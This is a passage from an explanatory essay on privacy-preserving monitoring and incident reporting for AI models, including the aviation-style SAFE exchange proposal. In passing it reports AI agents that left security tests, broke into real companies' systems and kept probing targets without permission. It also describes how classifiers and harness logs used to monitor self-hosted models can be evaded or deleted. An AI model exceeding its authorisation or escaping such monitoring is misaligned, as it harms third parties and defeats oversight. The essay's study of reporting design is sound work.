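| C | 5 | −88 (with A), −250 (with B) | −333 |
| Total | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The collector receives 508, −167 and −333, which reveal nothing useful separately but add up to 8. Real systems use much larger random numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes every possible number equally likely to be sent.

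If clinic C goes offline before it sends its number, the random numbers it shared with the others no longer cancel out. Earlier systems handled this by having participants exchange several rounds of messages, which is awkward for phones and laptops that may disconnect at any time. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a newer Google system in which each device sends one encrypted message. The server adds the encrypted messages together, and small committees of devices then help it decrypt only the total, with differentially private noise already included.

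A contributor has to trust the software on their own machine and trust that enough committee members will refuse to help the server cheat. The other contributors also have to be real. A dishonest collector that invented two of the three clinics could subtract their numbers from the total to find the third clinic's number. Adding noise limits what the collector would learn. Without noise, the total can expose someone even if everyone follows the rules. For example, a total of zero would reveal that a clinic reported no incidents after telling its patients that it had one.

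### Sealed hardware

Secure aggregation works well for adding numbers but is impractical for having a language model read encrypted conversations. For that task, Google uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor and its memory that the computer's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to inspect. The chip can also produce a signed fingerprint of the program running there, so outsiders can check which program it is.

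Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes how the company uses this for Recorder, the sound-recording app on its Pixel phones. The basic process, which Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, set out in technical detail, goes as follows:

1. The phone encrypts the data and attaches a list of the processing steps it allows.
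2. Google's server stores the encrypted data but doesn't have the key.
3. A separate key service checks the fingerprint and releases the key only to an allowed program in properly configured sealed hardware.
4. Inside the hardware, one of Google's Gemma models reads the data and answers a question about it.
5. Another program counts the answers and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the hardware.

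Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* calls the key service a ledger and describes an earlier use of it to find words missing from phones' dictionaries.

Users have to trust the chip maker, because anyone with its signing keys could fake a fingerprint. They also have to trust that somebody competent has read the program, since the fingerprint identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe. Google has published the code, so outsiders can check it. Attacks on the hardware are a more serious worry. Gascón and Raykova acknowledge that researchers regularly find side channels, which let attackers infer secret data from signs such as timing or memory use, and will probably find more. Google's newer system runs secure aggregation inside sealed hardware, so that breaking the hardware alone would not expose anyone's data. The phone has to work out the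 numbers before this system can total them.

Sealed hardware also limits which models can read the conversations. According to slides from a 2026 talk, published by USENIX, Google's current system uses a Gemma model with four billion parameters, runs only on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. Models with more than 20 billion parameters are still difficult to run. A small model will probably misjudge more of the conversations where harm depends on specialist knowledge.

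### What would run on a deployer's machine

Google can build reporting into its own app, but each deployer of a self-hosted model has to agree to install a reporting program. Suppose 400 clinics use versions of the volunteer's medical model and are willing to help count its mistakes.

A clinic could send encrypted conversations to sealed hardware elsewhere, but if it wants patient records to stay in the building, all the processing has to run on its own machine. A program there would use a classifier to assign each logged conversation to a category from a fixed list, such as "possible wrong dose" or "nothing notable". It would then limit how many reports the clinic sends, encrypt the counts for secure aggregation and delete its working files. Whoever collects the data would receive only the total for all 400 clinics. Google's experience suggests that a small classifier can run without a graphics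 card, so most clinics that can run a medical model could also run the classifier.

The classifier's mistakes may matter much more than the noise. Suppose the clinics have 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a wrong dose. A classifier that finds 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would report about 1,090. That is about eleven times the true number, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 makes no practical difference.

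To correct it, a pharmacist at each clinic could check a random sample of the flagged conversations, and the clinics could add up the results by the same method. If 8% of the sampled flags were right, the collector would know that about 90 of all the flagged conversations contained real mistakes. The pharmacists would also need to check some unflagged conversations to learn what the classifier missed. Google plans something similar for SafetyCore, the part of Android that helps warn people about unwanted content. According to Gascón and Raykova, totals will show how often its detections are correct while the content stays on the phone.

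### Who writes the classifier

The model's developer knows the most about how it fails, but benefits if the classifier finds few failures. A government might add categories that cover lawful speech, as many users of open models fear. Clinics know what a wrong dose looks like but may not know how to build a classifier. It would be sensible for clinicians to define the categories and engineers to build the classifier. The code and every change to it would be published, and clinics could refuse an update.

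Publishing the classifier would let a fraudster practise against it until it flagged nothing. But keeping it secret would achieve little if the fraudster runs the model at home, because they can delete the classifier. Secrecy is more useful at a hosted service, where users can't remove the classifier.

The classifier's designers have to plan for being unable to see its errors. The three outside teams in Anthropic's trial had this problem even though Anthropic's staff could check the results for them. In the clinics' case, nobody would have all the conversations. The designers could test the classifier on invented cases, then have several clinics run it for a month and compare its answers with their own records before the other clinics install it.

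### Limiting false submissions

Secure aggregation makes false reports harder to find. If one clinic reported 10,000 incidents and the others reported one or two each, a collector who could see each clinic's count would notice. With secure aggregation, the collector sees only an implausibly high total and can't tell which clinic caused it.

A cryptographic proof can solve part of this problem. Each clinic proves that its encrypted number lies within an allowed range, such as 0 to 5, without revealing the number. The collector rejects any message without a valid proof. One dishonest clinic could then change the total by at most five, so the limit that keeps the noise low also reduces the damage from a false report.

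The limit is useless if one person can pose as 1,000 clinics. A collector could give each registered clinic one token a month and accept one report per token, using a method that prevents the collector from matching tokens with clinics. This is feasible because clinics have licences. People who run models at home would have to identify themselves to get a token, and many would refuse. Without registration, a competitor who wanted to make a model look dangerous could create thousands of installations that all reported incidents, so counts from home users deserve much less confidence.

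Sealed hardware on the contributor's machine could prove that the reporting program was unmodified, but not that the conversations it read were genuine or complete.

### Unusual outputs from fine-tuned models

A classifier that works on ordinary chatbots can fail on a fine-tuned model. The clinic's assistant might answer only "120 mg × 3/d" because its training examples were written that way. The classifier would need the child's weight, the name of the drug and the guideline to judge this answer. A general safety classifier has none of these, and might flag the conversation for mentioning drugs. Clio found similar false alarms from Anthropic's own classifiers, which had flagged people asking for help with their CVs or with the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

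A fixed keyword list can also obscure failures in specialised models. Urania's 200 keywords may suit general conversation, but a model fine-tuned for shipping contracts would produce text that matches few of them, so its failures would end up under a vague heading. Urania's instructions also tell the summarising model to ignore conversations that aren't in English, so anyone who copied them unchanged would miss faults in a model fine-tuned for Georgian or Hindi.

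Asking the fine-tuned model to classify its own conversations would be worse. If the training that introduced the dosing error also led the model to treat the wrong dose as correct, it would not flag the error. The classifier should be a separate model, with a category for conversations it can't interpret. The collector could infer from a sudden rise in that category that the classifier no longer suits the models in use, but not what was wrong with those models.

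Where the classifier lacks the knowledge to detect mistakes, people can report them instead. A pharmacist who notices a wrong dose could press a button, and the program would add one to the clinic's encrypted total. This would miss mistakes that nobody notices, but each report would come from someone able to recognise one.

### Why aggregate results hide rare, grave events

A minimum group size removes rare events completely. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations contain about ten cases, and a system that drops groups smaller than 50 will discard them. It would need about five million conversations to publish anything about the fault, and all 50 cases would have to land in the same cluster. Anthropic's plan to raise its minimum will protect users better but hide more faults. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example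 of extreme misuse".

Differential privacy causes a more basic conflict, because its purpose is to make the published result almost the same with or without any one person. Suppose a collector wants an alarm that goes off when the noisy count of attempts to make a biological weapon is unusually high. It accepts a false alarm in 1% of the months with no attempts. With one report per contributor and ε = 1, the alarm has to be set at about 3.9. The chance that it goes off then depends on how many different contributors report an attempt:

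| True number of attempts | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

A better formula can't make the alarm reliable at detecting a single attempt. Under differential privacy, one person's data can make any result, including an alarm, at most 2.72 times as likely. If the alarm goes off by mistake 1% of the time, it can detect a single person at most 2.7% of the time.

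The table shows that faults are easier to detect than lone attackers. Ten clinics with the same wrong dose would almost certainly set off the alarm if the noise is added to the total and the system has no minimum group size. For finding clusters of ten, secure aggregation with a small amount of noise is therefore better than Clio's thresholds or noise on each device. Watching many categories at once makes detection harder. With 200 categories, a 1% monthly rate of false alarms in each would produce about two false alarms a month. To reduce the chance of any false alarm to about 1% a month, the collector would have to raise each threshold to about 9.2, and ten incidents would then set off the alarm only 77% of the time.

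Collecting reports for longer also helps with faults, since ten incidents a month become 120 in a year, but patients could be getting the wrong dose all that time.

Anthropic handles the conflict by running Clio with all its protections for research and with fewer for safety investigations. In those investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam this way, although no single conversation broke its rules. No outsider could investigate self-hosted models like this.

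The deployer, however, can see a single event on its own machine without any noise. The program that prepares the clinic's monthly count could also warn the pharmacist as soon as it flags a possible overdose. The clinic could then investigate and file an incident report about an invented child, as described earlier, without waiting for 49 other clinics to make the same mistake. Totals would cover the common faults, and voluntary reports would cover some of the rare ones. Someone running a model alone to hurt people would get the same warning but ignore it.

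## Trusted intermediaries that publish only aggregate results

A trusted intermediary receives sensitive reports or data from many parties and releases only de-identified or aggregate findings. It could give a clinic that has traced a wrong dose to its AI model somewhere to send the report. Otherwise, the model's developer may ignore the report, a regulator may open an investigation, or a post on a public forum may reach the patient's family before the clinic has spoken to them. American aviation has had a trusted intermediary since 1976, and a group of technology companies proposed one for AI in August 2026.

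### What a pilot gets for admitting a mistake

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, pilot Gabriel Accascina describes using the aviation reporting system after he briefly flew through the corner of tightly controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, so he thought he had permission to enter, but the controller had told him to stay out. The incident had no consequences, but he reported it because the same misunderstanding could happen to another pilot in worse conditions.

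His report went to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which also takes reports from controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can punish pilots, pays for the system, but NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, runs it and holds the reports.

The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip as proof of filing and remove other identifying details before the report enters the database. NASA then no longer has the reporter's name, so it can't reveal it, even by accident.

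If the FAA later finds that the pilot inadvertently broke a rule, it waives the penalty as long as the pilot has proof of reporting it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or repeat offenders.

NASA publishes the de-identified reports in a database that anyone can search, and discusses some of them in a bulletin called CALLBACK. If a report reveals a hazard that needs attention, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the people who can fix it but doesn't say who reported it. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the name still attached. Pilots know this before they file.

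TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary by an AI agent company, says NASA's reporting system has received more than a million reports without ever exposing a reporter's identity. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong, because reporting is voluntary and NASA doesn't verify most reports. If reports of airspace errors doubled in a year, pilots might be making twice as many errors or might only have become more willing to admit them. Pilots also have more reason to report a mistake when they think a controller saw it, so errors that show up on radar are probably overrepresented. NASA advises treating the number of reports on a subject as the minimum number of such events.

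### Pooling the records of competing companies

Two other American programmes collect companies' records instead of individuals' accounts. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data for both.

Airlines and the FAA set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007. Airlines that operate nearly all US commercial flights send flight-recorder data and staff safety reports to MITRE, which combines them and looks for hazards that no airline could recognise alone, such as an approach route that repeatedly sets off warnings about nearby hills. An airline can compare its own rate of such warnings with the combined rate, but it can't look up a competitor's. The FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone.

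ASIAS has an advantage over ASRS because aircraft record every flight, including the uneventful ones. MITRE can therefore calculate the number of warnings per thousand flights without relying on pilots to report them.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), begun in 2018, does something similar for cars. Manufacturers tell MITRE which safety features each car has, and the US road safety regulator supplies police crash records from the states. MITRE matches the two using each car's identification number. A 2025 study of about 98 million vehicles found that automatic emergency braking reduced crashes in which a car hit the one in front by 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023. The version that detects pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by about 9%, an effect that was not clear in an earlier study with about half as many vehicles.

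The PARTS figures have weaknesses too. Police records leave out many minor crashes, and the manufacturers' data show whether a car came with automatic braking but not whether the driver had switched it off. PARTS also publishes only combined results, so a car buyer can't use them to choose a manufacturer.

An AI version of these programmes would need records of ordinary use as well as failures. Inference providers have such records, and the 400 clinics in the earlier example might too. The clinics could report how many conversations their assistants had along with the number of wrong doses. Home users' records would be much harder to collect, so an intermediary for home users would have to work more like ASRS.

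### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The AI proposal came out of the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to develop shared tools for AI security. About a week later, the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and turn them into advice for other organisations. It would cover both open and proprietary systems.

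THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists a broad prospective membership of developers, deployers, business customers, independent security researchers, critical infrastructure operators, and hosting and cloud companies. Hosts are especially useful for monitoring open models because they may have records that a model's developer lacks. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

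Members would have to report an incident if an AI system got into someone else's system without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that they would also report some near misses. A company could not excuse an incident by saying that its model believed it was in a simulation. This clause is aimed at cases like the recent ones in which models left security tests and attacked real companies.

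The draft sets several deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report:

| Time limit | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers whose data have credibly been at risk |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

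These time limits are short by current standards. The security company Manifold has compiled 59 public incidents in which AI agents did harmful things that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the cause. Manifold sells AI security, so it benefits from showing that there is a problem, but its list can't include incidents that companies never disclosed, so the real record is probably worse. However, Cybersecurity Dive quotes SAFE's 30-day limit as "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company's lawyers could interpret those exceptions broadly.

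Members would also preserve evidence, including prompts, tool calls, logs, settings, model and safeguard versions, and a timeline. Investigators could examine whether a cloud company or a tool had undermined a protection the member relied on. SAFE might publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings based on many such investigations. For example, if agents kept reaching real systems by mistake, it could recommend blocking all outgoing network traffic except to approved targets, and stopping an agent automatically when its permissions are unclear.

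Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the programme is modelled on ASRS, with the harness serving as the flight recorder. A harness is the software that lets a model observe its surroundings and act. The flight recorder comparison fits ASIAS better, since ASIAS uses recorder data while ASRS depends on written reports. The comparison also does not hold for self-hosted models, because anyone who runs an open harness can delete the part that keeps the log, whereas airlines are not allowed to remove flight recorders.

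The clinic's wrong dose would probably not qualify for SAFE, because nobody broke into anything, no confidential information leaked, and the assistant didn't probe a target. The security companies that drafted the proposal started with the incidents they know, as McGregor recommends that governments do. Accascina thinks the founding members' categories and working habits will be hard to change by the end of a pilot phase, so people with other concerns should get involved before it begins. A hospital association would be a good candidate, because it could ask for a category for harmful advice.

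### Where SAFE stands

The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software projects, on 2 September 2026. That month the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE was a proposal and had no reports to publish.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were not members of SAFE in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance. SAFE therefore would not have obliged OpenAI to report the attack that inspired it. Hugging Face, as the victim and a member, could have reported it. This is a strength of the design, because a victim can describe an attack without help from the company whose model carried it out. But the victim usually can't say which instructions the model had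 or why its safeguards failed.

At a conference in Prague, a questioner asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether the alliance was only symbolic. He acknowledged that companies will always ask whether sharing is in their own interest, and pointed to the hundreds of organisations waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. The long queue shows that companies want to join, but they may still be unwilling to report their failures, which is a much greater burden than joining.

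The vetting could also limit what SAFE learns about open models. Weatherford said members may not want some organisations in the alliance. If these include the Chinese developers whose models account for nearly half of the open-weight traffic on OpenRouter, SAFE would have to learn about those models from hosts and deployers.

### An independent holder and legal protection

Critics have compared SAFE with ASRS and found two important parts missing. The table shows how the designs differ, with SAFE as the draft describes it:

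| Part | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Individuals working in aviation | Mainly member organisations |
| Who holds the reports | NASA, which is separate from the regulator and the airlines | The exchange itself |
| Removal of identities | NASA returns the name strip and keeps no copy | A principle, with no procedure yet |
| Protection for submitters | Waiver of FAA penalties for inadvertent violations | None |
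| What the public gets | De-identified reports and bulletins | Recommendations and some preliminary reports |
| Passing on a grave case | NASA sends accidents and crimes to the authorities | The member tells those affected |

In August, TinyFish (2026) objected that reports would go to the alliance instead of an independent third party. The move to the Linux Foundation partly answers this objection, because Nvidia no longer runs the alliance. But companies pay to be members of the Foundation, and SAFE's members would still help govern it.

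An intermediary can be trustworthy even if companies fund it. The FAA pays for ASRS, and pilots trust the system because the FAA can't see who filed. SAFE could adopt the same rule by having a small staff at the Foundation read the reports and letting no member, including Nvidia, see another member's. The draft promises only that no single vendor will control the findings, so several vendors could still control them together.

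Accascina suggests that public bodies such as the OECD help define incidents and distribute the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. That would give people outside the membership some influence over what counts as an incident, but it wouldn't settle who holds the reports.

The lack of legal protection is harder to fix, because only governments can provide most of it. TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so the prompts and logs that a member preserves for SAFE could become evidence against it in court. Nvidia says in Axios that companies want to take part anyway. Julien Soriano, one of its security executives, said there had been "very little pushback". His optimism has some basis, because security firms already exchange information about attacks. But they mostly share what criminals did to them or their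 customers, whereas a company that reports to SAFE may have to admit what its own model did to somebody else.

Even an exact copy of the pilots' waiver might not help such a company. The waiver excludes accidents and crimes, while SAFE's main category is unauthorised access to someone else's system, which can be a crime. ASRS mostly deals with smaller mistakes, though the Linux Foundation's announcement misleadingly describes it as a system for analysing flight accidents. A regulator can more easily forgive a mistake that hurt nobody, so the case for immunity is strongest for near misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects near misses to be SAFE's most valuable reports because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

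The waiver also covers only the regulator's penalties, so an injured passenger can still sue. Companies that keep AI failures quiet often fear lawsuits more than fines, as McGregor explained, and they would need a different kind of protection. Under a 2005 American law, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, and a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain that analysis but can still get the medical record. A similar law for AI could protect the clinic's account of how its model went wrong while leaving the nurse's question and the model's answer available to the court. This seems fair to both sides, because the family keeps the evidence it would have had without the clinic's investigation.

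Immunity is also worth less to people who are unlikely to be caught. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 30% chance that a controller noticed a mistake, and that the penalty would be a 60-day suspension. Filing a report saves the pilot an expected 18 days. If a clinic with a private server puts the chance of discovery at 1%, a waiver of the same penalty saves it an expected 0.6 days, which may not justify the effort of writing the report. In a comment under Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores notes that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without its pilot's help, whereas a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no such leverage. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists, which is a modest claim and probably the right one for now.

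### Hubs run by governments

A government could supply the leverage and legal protection that a private exchange lacks. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposed a voluntary national hub through which a federal agency, probably NIST, would receive confidential reports of AI failures and security breaches. Only government agencies would see sensitive details about the systems. The same year, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and complaints from the public. The CSET design would suit open models better because a nurse or the child's parents could complain even if the clinic had no duty to report.

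A government also has to decide what kind of agency should run the hub. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examine nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and compare those run by regulators with those run by other agencies. A regulator can demand missing information and order a company to fix a fault. But a company that expects a regulator to use a report against it will describe the incident as briefly as the law permits. An agency without those powers is likely to receive more information, but it can only ask the company to fix the fault.

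Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents, and pilots can choose to report smaller errors to NASA. For AI, the natural arrangement would be for a regulator to receive the reports required by law and a separate body to receive voluntary ones. NIST is a plausible candidate for the second role because it sets standards and doesn't fine companies. However, people who distrust the government altogether may trust NIST no more than a regulator, and the public can also request an agency's records unless an exemption applies. Removing names from reports quickly helps with both problems.

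Current legal duties leave many gaps that a voluntary hub could fill. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says California officials decided that even the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another. Kara recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and testing safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The first recommendation would partly reduce the need for the second, because companies need less reward for reporting what the law already requires. A safe harbour would therefore matter most for the detail in a report and for incidents that nobody else would have discovered.

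Attendees made similar requests at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, which drew more than 400 people. Their recommendations included common report formats and coordinated ways of sharing information, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Common formats are less controversial than immunity and would help even if several hubs emerged. If SAFE, a government hub and a medical body all recorded the hash of the model file, someone could link their reports about the volunteer's medical model without learning which clinics had sent them.

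### What the public can't check

When an intermediary publishes only totals, readers must trust that they are accurate. Suppose a hub announces that 400 clinics recorded 12 wrong doses in a year. A reader can't tell whether the hub discarded another 30 reports as duplicates, or filed them under "inaccurate output" because a large sponsor preferred the milder term. With a published database like NASA's, a researcher can at least read the accounts and dispute the analysts' classifications.

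Totals can also hide a group that is doing badly. Suppose the volunteer releases a new version of the medical model, and the clinics report these results for the same number of conversations before and after:

| Conversations | Wrong doses before | Wrong doses after |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 in English | 90 | 45 |
| 100,000 in Georgian | 10 | 40 |
| Total: 1,000,000 | 100 | 85 |

If the hub publishes only the total, the new version appears to have reduced errors by 15%, even though Georgian-speaking patients are four times as likely to get a wrong dose as before. The hub could publish a separate total for each language, but if only two clinics work in Georgian, each could subtract its own errors from the Georgian total and learn the other's.

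Car buyers face the same difficulty with PARTS. If seven manufacturers of equal size had braking systems that prevented 55% of the relevant crashes and an eighth had one that prevented 15%, the average would be 50%. Buyers of the eighth manufacturer's cars would think they were much better protected than they were. These figures are invented, and the real differences may be small, but the published results don't show whether they are.

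Confidentiality can keep information from the officials who are supposed to act on it. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's own inspectors still had limited access to ASIAS. The airlines had agreed to share their data on the understanding that the FAA would not use it against them, and an inspector who had seen one airline's poor results would find it hard to disregard them during a visit.

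A hub that has deleted its submitters' names can't contact them with a warning. If its analysts realise in June that a clinic's report from March described the beginning of a serious fault, they no longer know whom to call. The hub could partly solve this by giving each submitter a random code and posting messages that only someone with the code could open. The clinic could then check for messages every week without revealing who it was. To reach clinics that run the same model but have never reported anything, the hub would still need to issue a public warning or send one through the program that runs the model.

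### Audits and wider access

An audit can make the totals more credible without making the reports public. Before the hub deleted the details, an outside auditor chosen by someone other than the sponsors would read a random sample of reports and classify them independently. If the auditor agreed with the hub on all 300 reports in a sample, the true rate of disagreement would probably be below 1%. The auditor should also sample the discarded reports, because discarding valid reports would be the easiest way for a hub to make its figures look better.

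Submitters could help with this check if the hub published the receipt numbers of the reports in each total. A clinic whose number was missing would know that the hub had left out its report, and nobody else would learn anything from the numbers. The auditor would still have to check that the hub had put each report in the right category.

Some people need more than totals, and a hub can give them access under stricter conditions. A university team studying medical errors might send questions to the hub and receive the answers after a privacy check, as the outside teams did in Anthropic's trial. A repository might get the hash of a faulty file before the public does, so that it can prepare a warning. The danger is that members would learn far more than everyone else. Accascina points out that AI development happens wherever people have weights and computing power, so developers outside the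 membership would keep repeating mistakes that members already understood.

He proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons be public by default. Exceptions would need a documented reason and a time limit, and would have to be open to review. The organisation involved could correct mistakes and point out risks in publishing, but it would not make the final decision. This would be a good rule for SAFE, whose draft allows a preliminary report to be delayed for legal reasons without specifying who judges them.

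### When one case is too serious to keep confidential

A hub also needs to decide in advance which individual cases it will pass on. NASA's exceptions work because they are narrow and pilots know them before they file. If a hub made a new exception after receiving an alarming report, it might prevent a disaster but lose the trust of people who were considering filing reports.

People at risk from an open model usually need to know which model is at fault, not who reported it. After learning of the wrong dose, the hub could repeat the test on the medical model, then tell Hugging Face and the inference providers which file gives dangerous answers, without naming the clinic. If the fault lay in an adapter that only one clinic used, the hub would have to be careful, because naming the adapter would identify the clinic and there would be no other users to warn.

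Deliberate misuse is different because stopping it may require identifying a person. If an inference provider reports that a customer seems to be planning an attack, the provider knows the account and can go to the police itself, so a hub for aggregate results has little reason to hold the customer's name. The hub could tell the provider whom to contact and record the case without the customer's details.

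Every exception to a hub's confidentiality will probably deter some reports. Suppose a hub that never discloses individual reports receives 200 a year, two of which describe a continuing danger. If a new rule lets it disclose submitters' names in such cases, and half of the submitters stop reporting, it will receive about 100 reports, one of them describing a continuing danger. The hub can now act on that case, but it has lost about 100 reports that might have revealed common faults. If the rule lets the hub disclose only the model's name, fewer submitters should be deterred. A hub could therefore start with the narrower rule and widen it only if it proves inadequate in grave cases.

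Somebody has to be available to apply the rule, because an analyst who reads reports once a month is too slow when clinics are giving children the wrong dose every day. It would be reasonable for a person with medical knowledge to read any report of serious injury within a day, and for a second person to approve the warning. The hub would later publish how many warnings it had issued and how many were mistaken.

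### Would a hobbyist report anything?

SAFE offers little to a person who runs a modified model on a gaming computer. Its duties fall on member organisations, and the Linux Foundation is already vetting a long queue of companies. Independent security researchers may take part, but a hobbyist who noticed something odd would probably not apply to join an alliance before reporting it.

Other projects have tried to make reporting easier for individuals. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) presented a standard report form and legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith researchers. It also recommended a central organisation to pass each flaw to everyone affected by it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, introduced FLARE-AI, an open-source system meant to do much of this. Anyone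 can report a flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system once, and FLARE-AI sends the report to all the organisations that need it. When it launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

The waiver offered to pilots who file reports doesn't suit hobbyists. To claim it, a pilot must eventually show proof of filing under their own name. An anonymous hobbyist can't do that, but is also unlikely to need immunity. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards in breach of its licence has more to fear, and might report only if the developer had promised not to pursue people who report in good faith.

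If hobbyists are like the ChatGPT users who rated hospitals and technology companies much the same, a respected operator would not be enough to persuade them, and the form itself would have to make reporting safe. It could ask for the file's hash, the settings and a prompt that the hobbyist had rewritten to remove personal details. It wouldn't ask for an account or an email address, and the hub would promise not to store the sender's IP address. People who doubted that promise could use an anonymising network.

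Such a form would also attract jokes and false accusations. A hub can screen out many of these because anyone can download an open model. Whoever sent the report, the hub's staff can fetch the file with the reported hash, run the prompt a few hundred times and see whether the fault appears. Repeated runs of the same file also reduce a problem raised by participants in NIST's workshop, that AI incidents are hard to reproduce. Testing costs money, so the hub would have to start with reports of the most serious faults.

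The hub could not confirm this way that anyone had been hurt. An anonymous message saying that a chatbot drove somebody's brother to despair may be true, and the hub may even get the same model to produce cruel answers, but it could not find out what happened to the brother.

Some hobbyists will prefer to post on r/LocalLLaMA, where they get an answer within the hour and perhaps some admiration for finding the fault. The hub could read the forum and test the faults people describe there, including those reported by people who have never heard of the hub.
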